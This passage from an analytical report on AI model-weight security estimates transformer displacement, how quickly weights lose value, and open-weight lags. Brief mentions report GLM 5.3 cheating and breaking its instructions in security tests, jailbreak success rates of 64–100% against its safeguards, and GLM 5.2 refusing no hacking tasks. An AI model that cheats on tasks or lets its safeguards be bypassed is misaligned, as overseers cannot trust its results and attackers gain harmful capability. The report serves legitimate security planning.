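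The cortex is good evidence that another method exists, but it doesn't show that language models will fall short or when the paradigm would change. Byrnes believes they will fall short but declines to argue for that in the essay. Byrnes's estimate is "probably 5–25 years", with the caveat that nobody really knows. The essay is from 2025, so the range starts in 2030. Even Byrnes, one of the firmest believers in displacement, seems to think it less likely within three years than Lindy's law implies.

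Byrnes also answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but says that some discoveries are just hard. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians proved it in November 2026 with the help of AI. The long wait supports Byrnes's point, but AI's role in the proof fits less well with his prediction that language models will help find the next paradigm only in the way that Google or a programming library helps.

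Like the transformer's critics, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a successor. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him betting on an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The essay also argues that the transformer's worst properties follow from its mathematics, so more data and computing power won't fix them.

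Predictions of a hard ceiling have a poor record. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, notes that no known law limits language models in the way that physics rules out a tower to the moon. He had predicted a few limits himself, and models had passed them. He asked sceptics to name in advance a capability that would change their minds, and listed candidates, several of which models had already partly achieved. He thought the production of new knowledge might be the last one left, though he found it hard to define because most new things apply old ideas to different problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation tasks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the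 proof invents a completely new construction, which looks like new knowledge by any reasonable definition.

The sceptics still have a case about long, open-ended work. Byrnes's test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. Epoch AI ran a more modest test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), giving six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. More of the same training could close this gap, or the gap could be the kind of limitation LeCun and Byrnes describe.

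### What surveys of experts can tell

Sceptics often quote AAAI's finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. AAAI surveyed its community for its March 2025 report, and 475 people took part. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and around a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a proportion of roughly 150 to 260 people.

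The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Someone who thought in 2024 that models needed to learn to reason step by step could have called scaling insufficient, and reasoning training would have proved them right without making any existing weights obsolete. The question also gives no date. It measures doubt about how far current methods can go, which is a poor guide to when the leading companies will abandon them.

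Later results have weakened some of the respondents' other views. About 62% of those who answered the question on reasoning thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning methods that manipulate explicit facts and rules. Language models have since found proofs of theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, though symbolic programs checked several of those proofs.

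Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that include the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after a 2025 survey asked experts how likely this was by 2040. In that survey, which Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel survey, conducted in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, put the median at 2047. The panel's standard for AGI was demanding: AI must outperform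 a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Even so, the near-term answers suggest that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. The experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

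### What a year of progress rules out

The autumn's results don't look like a plateau. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which humans can solve every environment, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the leading models scored under 1% in March. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s.

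Progress like this is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't help distinguish continuity from displacement, because a new recipe would also raise the scores. Suppose someone began 2026 giving continuity a 60% chance for the year, and displacement and a plateau 20% each. Suppose too that results this strong had a 90% chance of appearing under continuity or displacement and a 10% chance under a plateau. After seeing them, that person should raise continuity to 73% and displacement to 24%, and lower a plateau to 3%.

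Smooth progress can hide changes in how developers achieve it. When Carlini wrote in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had just proved only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and he wondered whether companies would spend ten times as much for models that were hardly better. Companies kept improving their models partly by shifting effort into reasoning training. That was a refinement, but a change of architecture might look the same from outside, since the leading companies do not publish the designs of their best models.

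A good year also does not show how long the present recipe can last. As Sarma and colleagues note, extending a trend assumes that it continues, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a stall. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) puts the remaining room for growth at "a few more orders of magnitude" of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better techniques), although parts of the recipe seem to be nearing their limits. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of training compute at four- to sixfold a year, and techniques that halve the computing needed every eight months multiply that by another 2.8. If "a few" means three, companies would use up the remaining room in two and a half to three years at the combined rate. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only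 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that pace, the same room would last about three and a half years, but progress would be slower.

Money could run out first. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme, whose budget grew fortyfold in seven years and then shrank once the public asked what it was getting in return. The comparison is weaker now that AI companies have large revenues, but they also need far more capital than in early 2025. Sarma and colleagues treat the industry's spending, over $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast that AI will keep improving. They add that the companies spending the most often make the boldest claims, so the spending isn't evidence independent of those claims.

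### Short and long timelines

Forecasters who track the same results disagree by many years about when AI will surpass human experts. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

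These forecasts predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. A short timeline doesn't imply that transformers will remain dominant. If AI can do the work of the best researchers in 2027, a plateau soon afterwards becomes unlikely, but those systems might either refine the transformer or replace it. A longer timeline leaves more years for another architecture to displace it. By Lindy's law, transformers have a 39% chance of still leading in 2040, Erdil's median, and a 27% chance in 2050, the expert panel's median. If both the law and these late dates are right, AGI will probably use something else.

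Traders on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* have put the chance at 44%. Under the market's rules, a model is a transformer if it combines information from different parts of the text mainly through attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another. Variants of attention that need less compute also count. This rule can settle mixed cases such as Jamba, a language model with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, which probably wouldn't count as a transformer.

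### A bet that falls due on New Year's Day

The researchers Sasha Rush, of Cornell, and Jonathan Frankle have a public bet on whether transformers will still lead on 1 January 2027. Under the terms quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on that date, and Rush wins otherwise. Rush has said that a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, counts as a transformer if the parts are transformers. Nobody seems to have settled whether hybrids like Jamba count.

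In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush explained the choice of side in the bet. A design called S4, a forerunner of Mamba, was doing well on several tasks, and Rush wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. Even then, Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." A company training a very large model has to plan years ahead and will avoid big changes. Chip makers then build the transformer into their hardware, which makes it even harder for other designs to compete.

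Rush's prediction looks sound. With less than four weeks to go, no other architecture is known to lead on language benchmarks. The forecasting site Metaculus opened its own version of the question in 2024. Its forecast puts the chance of a transformer win at 98%, up from an earlier 90%, though only 19 people have contributed. Manifold's market on the bet has stood at 64%, which may partly reflect doubt about how the two bettors would judge a hybrid.

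The bet is also a small test of Lindy's law. When Rush spoke in October 2022, transformers were a little over five years old and the bet had just over four years to run, so the law implied about a 45% chance that they would be replaced before it ended. Rush, who knew the field and had bet on change, thought replacement less likely than not, for reasons that still apply. One outcome can't refute a 45% forecast, but Rush's reasons and the time a successor would need to scale up are grounds for lowering the 25% for the next three years to perhaps 15%.

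### Signs that would tell the forecasts apart

Falling returns to scale would be the clearest sign of a plateau. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by fewer than five points in a year while companies kept enlarging their training runs, a forecast of continuity would be hard to defend. As GPT-4.5 showed, one disappointing model would not be enough evidence of a plateau; several companies would have to run into the same trouble. A shrinking gap between open and closed models would fit a plateau at the frontier, but it could equally mean that techniques were spreading faster. Spending cuts would also be ambiguous, since investors can lose patience with a technology that still works.

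The best early evidence of displacement would come from small experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI plotted how the performance of transformers and LSTMs improved with size, and the curves differed. Anyone with moderate resources can make the same comparison for a new design by training it and a transformer at several sizes with equal computing power. Companies have a reason to try the new design at full scale if its advantage grows with size. A design whose advantage shrinks will probably remain a cheaper alternative for some tasks.

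Open-weight models offer another check, because anyone can inspect their architecture. If attention accounted for less than half of the computation in most new releases, developers behind the frontier would be moving away from the transformer. The architectures of leading models are harder to see. One hint of a new paradigm there would be a top model that cost barely more per word to run on a whole library of text than on a single page. Another would be a model whose weights changed from day to day as it learned from its users after release.

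AI companies will be the first to know that the paradigm is changing. If the current paradigm continues, they will keep retraining old models and reusing the parts. If engineers at a leading company instead began training a new design from random weights, the old weights would be losing their usefulness as a starting point, regardless of public benchmark results. It is unclear how much warning anyone else would get. Byrnes expects a successor to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with no more than about 30 person-years of work, which a small team could finish between two annual surveys of experts.

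## How fast a set of weights loses its value

A model loses most of its market value to ordinary competition within a year, even when no new paradigm arrives and the transformer architecture behind it stays in use.

### What happens to a model's sales

The best evidence on market value comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to almost every company's models through one connection and can switch models by changing a name in their code. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the weekly figures for February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the site. They multiplied each model's tokens by its list price to get its revenue, then matched that revenue to benchmark scores.

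The study looked at individual versions, each a fixed set of weights released on a particular date. An updated model counts as a new version, and the old one usually stays on sale unchanged. A version's ability is therefore constant, so any loss of customers must have another cause. The study was able to follow 176 versions for at least six months after launch. It classed 62 of them as frontier versions because they ranked in the top tenth of available models for ability when they were released.

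Buyers take a few weeks to adopt a new model, so the count starts four weeks after launch. The median frontier version loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of that point and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it has about 4% of that share left. Under other reasonable definitions of a frontier version, the half-life is between ten and fourteen weeks.

Individual models lost most of their share of revenue at different speeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18% of revenue after its launch in May 2024, then fell in steps to under 1% within a year as rivals released new models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release.

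To estimate who usually takes the lost share, the study used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, assuming that their appeal stays constant. A fall in their combined share in a given week then measures how much stronger the competition became, and the sales data show which models gained. By this measure, rivals' newer versions took 84% of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14%, and price changes explained almost nothing.

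This split is less certain than the speed of the decline. If buyers tend to stay with one developer, a new version takes more of its sales from its predecessor, and the share of the loss due to the developer's own versions rises to about a third. The split also depends on the minimum age used. Rivals account for 76 to 90% of the loss with a minimum between 12 and 45 weeks, but only 53% with a minimum of one year.

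A company whose weights have been stolen can't control how fast its rivals improve, but it can release its own next model sooner. The Sonnet case suggests that this can quickly reduce the stolen model's commercial value, though it doesn't limit what the thief can do with the model.

### Why rivals' progress sets the rate

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard model of demand. Each buyer chooses a model partly for its ability and partly for reasons of their own. If prices stay fixed, the market share of version $i$ is

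$$s_i = \frac{e^{\theta k_i}}{\sum_m e^{\theta k_m}},$$

where $k_i$ is the version's ability, the sum covers everything on sale, and $\theta$ is buyers' sensitivity to ability. The authors measure ability in standard deviations across the models on the market and estimate $\theta$ at 2.74. A version that is one standard deviation better than another, which is roughly a year of progress at the frontier, therefore attracts about fifteen times as many buyers at the same price.

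A released version has a fixed $k_i$, so its share changes only when the denominator does. If all the alternatives improve at a rate $g$, the version loses share at the rate

$$d = \theta(1 - s_i)g.$$

The factor $1 - s_i$ leaves out the version itself because it is not improving. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a frontier version holds on average 1.6% of the market in its first year, so $d$ is about 2.8 a year, or a loss of 94%. The formula is close to the accounting of who took the share, which uses neither $\theta$ nor $g$ and gives 2.56 for versions still on sale after a year.

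Under the formula, a new paradigm affects this part of the weights' value only by changing how fast rivals improve. If a new architecture kept progress at its present pace, today's weights would lose market share no faster than they now do to better transformers.

If rivals slow down, $d$ falls in proportion. In one case, every closed-model developer stops improving and only the open-weight alternative continues. If that alternative holds 19% of the market, a leading model would lose share at a rate of 0.53 a year, or about 41% of its share in the first year. This could last only until the open-weight models caught up, and then whatever had stopped the leaders might well stop them too.

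In a jump, unlike in ordinary competition, only one developer's models improve. Suppose a company with 27% of the market replaces its models with one that is a full standard deviation better. The denominator of the market-share formula becomes about 4.9 times as large ($0.73 + 0.27 \times 15.5$), so every other model ends up with about a fifth of its former share. With a jump twice that size, the others keep less than 2%. By the paper's estimate, buyers make half the adjustment in five and a half weeks. A new paradigm that produced such a jump could thus destroy a stolen model's competitive value in a few months, while ordinary competition takes about a year to do much the same.

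These predictions assume that buyers' sensitivity stays constant, but one version of the estimate fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. The paper suggests this may be because buyers have concentrated on a few top models that differ little from one another. A long plateau could lower the sensitivity further, since buyers who find several models good enough may care more about price or reliability. Old weights would then keep their value longer than the formula implies.

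### Some jobs don't need the latest model

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the authors repeated the analysis for each. The table shows seven of them.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life of a frontier version's share | Buyers' sensitivity to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
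| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 1.8 |

Programming makes up half the traffic, so it largely determines the overall figure. Programming buyers also gain the most from a slightly better model, because a coding agent fails when its model fails. Among people who chat with fictional characters, a model's share takes seven months to halve.

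Across the twelve uses, the formula's predictions are about right on average, even though it wasn't fitted to these rates of decline. They are less accurate for individual uses. Programming models lose share 38% faster than predicted. For translation models, the formula predicts a half-life of about 22 weeks, but their measured share doesn't fall at all. This is partly because buyers keep adopting a translation model for most of its first year, so the measurement mixes a slow rise with the later fall. Translation models do lose share when measured from each version's peak, at about a third of the predicted rate.

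How fast a stolen model loses its value to a hacker depends on the targets. Hacking is a lot like programming, so the model could lose its value within weeks if the hacker is competing with well-equipped defenders who always have the newest model. It would surely stay useful for longer against targets that haven't installed last year's security updates.

### Obsolete models still work

A version's share of revenue also falls more than its revenue in dollars. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose nine tenths of its share and still earn about as much as before. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median had lost 8% of its revenue in dollars, or 39% under another definition of the frontier. Both figures leave out versions that developers withdrew early. OpenRouter also grew faster than the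 AI companies themselves, so the fall of 67 to 78% based on the companies' own growth is probably the better estimate.

Dollar figures are hardly better than market share for judging danger. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, and large firms with negotiated contracts don't buy there. These customers leave a model because something better has appeared, even though the old one works as well as before. A thief using stolen weights to plan an attack can't simply switch to the newest closed model, because its developer might notice and close the account, so the thief has good reason to keep using the stolen copy.

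Developers usually announce a model version's retirement after about eleven months, when it has 2.5% of its peak share, and switch it off after sixteen. *Scrapyard AI* (Böhlen and Krishna, 2026) describes discarded models as "economically discarded rather than technically useless" and uses one, Meta's Llama 4, to describe what mining has done to landscapes in satellite images. When a developer retires a model, it switches off only its own copies.

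In the demand formula, a thief's sensitivity to ability is zero once the model is good enough for the job. Progress by rivals then doesn't make the stolen copy less useful, so threshold harm doesn't fade the way competitive value does. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was months behind the frontier when it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The danger from each flaw ended when users received the fix, however many better models had come out in the meantime.

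### What a thief could download instead

A theft adds less harm once anyone can download a model that is just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long that takes. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index designed to compare models over time.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would therefore have had an exclusive window of about nine weeks for general work. The window for its successor, Fable 5.2, was still open in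 December because no open-weight model had matched its score.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. That lag matters to a business that refuses to use Chinese models, but a thief would probably be willing to use them.

The OpenRouter data suggest a similar lag. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight version shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026, or from about nine months to four and a half at the frontier's present pace. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months instead of the six to nine that people had been debating.

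Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models have to understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

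Downloadable weights are useless to someone without the chips to run them. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. An attacker with only that sort of hardware would therefore wait closer to a year for a usable substitute, but couldn't run a stolen frontier model either.

### Why the lags differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the date at which people measure the lag. The summary of the cybersecurity result in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), compares the best open-weight model "today" with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The newsletter came out in October, but GLM 5.3 had come out in August. If the underlying analysis measures the lag in the same way, the lag at release was only four or five months, which fits the four to seven months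 that AISI found for earlier open models. The lag at release is the right one for estimating how long a thief has exclusive use of the ability.

How long stolen weights keep their value also depends on luck, because open-weight models improve unevenly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 had beaten every earlier open model. The gap was widest, at almost ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. A thief who stole a leading model in December 2024 expecting a ten-month lead over open models might have been left with a much shorter one.

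Abilities also differ in how easily others can copy them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers can pull ahead where they train directly on feedback from their users, which a company that gives away its weights mostly doesn't receive. Hacking might also be harder to copy. The leading companies filter dangerous requests, so a follower who trains on their models' answers gets fewer examples of the abilities that matter most for misuse.

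Benchmarks probably make all these gaps look smaller than they are. Developers can train towards a public test, knowingly or not, which would explain why *How far behind are open models?* found a lag about twice as long on private tests. Models can also cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM 5.3 broke its instructions, though it also carried out multi-stage attacks. Closed models sometimes cheat too, so cheating makes the gap look smaller only if the open model cheats more.

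Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. If two models both score 98%, the test can't show which is better. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, therefore compares open and closed models in each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Task length is a better measure here because it has no upper limit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle software tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, which puts open models 4.4 months behind. Both kinds are adequate for any task under eight hours.

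Even with a good test, the measured gap depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, a reader worked out that, on one set of scores, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind one group of closed models but eight to nine months behind another group that had passed the same threshold earlier. One of the people behind the analysis agreed and said some of the thresholds might be judgement calls.

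Mozilla's figures also show that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, because the gap has tended to widen again whenever the closed companies release their next models. For planning, four months is a fair estimate of the lag in general ability, with six or more for hacking and perhaps ten for unfamiliar problems.

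### Copying without stealing

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may be part of why the lag is so short. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build a competitor in their terms.

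Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

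Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the release of Fable 5.1. That is enough time to distill Fable 5.1, by collecting its answers and training an existing model on them, but probably too little to build a model of that size from scratch. So Moonshot must already have had a strong model. The dates don't rule out that it had distilled earlier American models too. Interconnects credits the earlier Kimi K3 to competent work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. It seems more plausible that distillation is one factor among several, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, which is to train the same model with and without the American models' answers.

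The answer affects how much weight security is worth. Suppose open-weight models trail by four months, and would trail by eight without distillation. While distillation continues, a thief gains at most four months by stealing a newly released model. If the American companies stopped it, the same theft would gain up to eight months, so their weights would become more attractive to steal. Stopping distillation and guarding weights therefore work better together. A company that can stop neither distillation nor theft can probably expect little from improving its defenses against only one of them.

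For an attacker, distillation is a poor substitute for theft, because it passes on only what the stronger model would answer. Most attackers will wait for someone else to distill the model and publish the result. The published model usually lacks the original's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

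### Models that nobody else has

All these lags are measured from the day a company releases a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who steals the weights before release has longer before they lose their value.

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to a real test. Anthropic announced it in the spring of 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, about four months after the announcement. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100%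 of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's testing centre agrees with them about GLM 5.3's hacking ability, and called it the most capable open-weight model of its kind.

So keeping Mythos from the public didn't keep its main dangerous ability scarce for long. Uren (2026) had argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, before GLM 5.3 existed. Uren was right about the direction, but "moot" is too strong. Someone who stole Mythos in the spring could have looked for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders. Some of the 10,000 flaws found will have stayed unfixed for more than four months, but a head start on that scale is still worth protecting.

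A model that a company keeps to itself should stay scarce for longer. Outsiders can't distil it because they never see its answers, and they may not even know it exists. Suppose such a model is half a standard deviation better than the best public one, which is about six months of progress, and that open-weight models trail the public frontier by four months. At the present pace, a would-be thief would have to wait ten months for an open-weight model to match it, two and a half times as long as for the best public model. If open-weight developers rely partly on distillation to keep up, the wait could be longer still, because they would have no better model to distil from once they had matched the best public one.

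The same model would also be worth more commercially. Under the demand formula, a model that is half a standard deviation better attracts about four times as many buyers at the same price. A thief with the means to run the model would have it before any customer could buy it. Its value lasts until rivals have something as good, and they may have unreleased models too.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the size of the internal lead. An unreleased model, such as the exploratory one that Anthropic told Axios it never intended to release, has no sales on OpenRouter and no entry on a public index, so the usual evidence that a model has become outdated never appears. A company that holds a model back because it is dangerous can't use market data to judge when the weights have stopped being worth stealing. It has to compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of each new open-weight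 release, and keep guarding the weights until a release matches those abilities.

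## What know-how survives a change of paradigm

Better models make a set of weights obsolete within about a year, but the company that trained them can still use what it learned. Displacement threatens that know-how too. The earlier estimate, that a 25% chance of displacement within three years lowers the value of protecting know-how by 14%, assumed that a new paradigm would make all of it worthless. If a fraction $f$ of its value survives, the reduction is only

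$$(1-f)\frac{h}{d+h},$$

where $d$ is the rate at which know-how loses value anyway and $h$ is the hazard rate of displacement. If half survives, the 14% becomes 7%. The fraction depends on how different the new method is and on which kind of know-how the thief has taken.

### What would still be useful

The table sorts a company's holdings by how well they would survive a change of paradigm. The entries are rough judgements. Most of the evidence is for the column on new architectures, because nobody has yet built a leading system with a different learning method.

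| Holding | New architecture, same learning method | New learning method | Comes with stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers can convert much of the ability | Perhaps useful as a tutor | Yes |
| Architecture details | Only the parts that stay | Little use | Mostly |
| Training recipes | Useful after retuning | Mostly obsolete | Hardly |
| Data pipelines | Useful | Useful if the system still learns from text | No |
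| Large-scale engineering | Useful after some rebuilding | Partly useful | No |
| Evaluation methods | Useful | Mostly useful | No |
| Chips | Useful if the design suits them | Uncertain | No |
| Staff judgement | Useful, sometimes misleading | Less reliable | No |

Evaluation methods should survive best, because a test of whether a model can find flaws in software works on any system that reads code and writes answers. It is harder to predict whether today's chips would remain useful. They are fastest at multiplying large grids of numbers, and researchers tend to design methods that take advantage of this. The 2024 redesign of Mamba, for example, made it rely more on such multiplications. A method modelled on the brain might be harder to adapt to these chips.

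Diffusion language models give some idea of how well training recipes carry over to a new paradigm. A standard language model writes one token at a time from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in many of them at each pass. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *LLaDA2.0* that settings developed for standard models often work poorly for diffusion models. They could still use a common method of training on human preferences after rewriting its formula. Reinforcement learning is harder to transfer because the usual formulas need the probability of a whole answer, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

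Some engineering also has to be redone. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) built models that replace half the attention layers with state-space layers, the family that includes Mamba. To train these models on long texts, they had to write new software for splitting the work across chips, which was up to 2.3 times as fast as the usual approach. A team that has run large transformers is well placed to do such work, even if it can't reuse all its old code.

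The assets most likely to keep their value after a change of paradigm are the ones a thief doesn't get with the weights. Someone who steals only the weights has the old model and most of its architecture, which are among the first things a new paradigm would devalue. An attacker who gets far enough into a company to take the weights may also find code and documents, but won't get the chips or the people. A new paradigm would therefore usually devalue a larger share of what the thief took than of what the company had.

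### What makes a technique worth stealing

The RAND study of algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 offers two ideas for judging how long a stolen technique stays useful. Transferability is how easily the technique works with other model families, hardware, tasks and types of data. Shelf life is how long the technique gives its owner an advantage, which can end when something better comes along or somebody else discovers the same technique.

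The study provides no measurements for either idea. It drew on 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and security. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for five classes of attacker and whether five levels of defence would stop them. The RAND team converted these yes-or-no ratings into scores, compared the attackers' strength with that of the defences, and adjusted the recommended defences where the two didn't match. The team also reviewed past thefts of intellectual property and interviewed some of the experts again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but nobody asked the experts to estimate how long the advantage from particular techniques would last.

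An approaching change of paradigm takes the most value from secret techniques that rivals were not about to discover. If something better supersedes a technique after three years on average, and a rival independently finds it after one year on average, the advantage lasts nine months on average, assuming constant and independent hazards. If the change of paradigm cuts the three years to one, the advantage still lasts six months. But if rivals would need ten years to find the technique, the same change cuts the advantage from 28 months to 11.

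Know-how keeps its value after a paradigm change if it transfers to the new kind of system. Training on human ratings, RAND's example of a technique worth stealing, has already transferred between very different systems. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 for networks that played video games and controlled simulated robots, and OpenAI later used it on large language models. It needs only a system that produces behaviour and people who can compare the results. By contrast, a method for compressing the memory that attention builds up as a model processes text is useless for a network without attention.

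Stolen insights give a thief what the RAND report calls "the capacity to build frontier AI". After a new paradigm displaces transformers, a technique like training on human ratings would still be part of that capacity, but one that only made transformers train faster would not, though a thief would have found it more valuable the year before.

### How slowly a developer's lead fades

The earlier calculation took its decay rate for know-how, 0.6 a year, from Zhang and colleagues, who estimated how long developers stay ahead. They followed 22 developers from March 2024 to October 2026 and defined a developer's lead as the ability of its best released model minus the average for the five leading developers. In 47 cases, a developer's own release raised its lead by at least 0.15 standard deviations. These rises averaged 0.51 standard deviations, of which 0.33 remained after six months and 0.20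 after a year.

This is a decay of 0.74 a year by their method. Counting only the 36 largest jumps gives 0.47, and an analysis that uses jumps of every size gives 0.67, so the published range is 0.5 to 0.7. The equivalent figure for a single version's revenue share is 3.2. At a rate of 0.6 a year, a developer loses half of a new lead in around 14 months.

The estimate for leads is imprecise. Its 90% interval runs from 0.17 to 1.42 in the main analysis, and the interval for the largest jumps includes zero. The 25% forecast of displacement lowers the value of protecting know-how by 36% instead of 14% if the true rate is 0.17, and by 6% if it is 1.42.

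The data also cover only one paradigm. As far as outsiders can tell, every leading developer of the period was selling transformer models. The biggest change in method was reasoning training, which let developers keep building on their existing models. No company in the data had to abandon its architecture, so the figures can't show how much of a lead would survive if one did.

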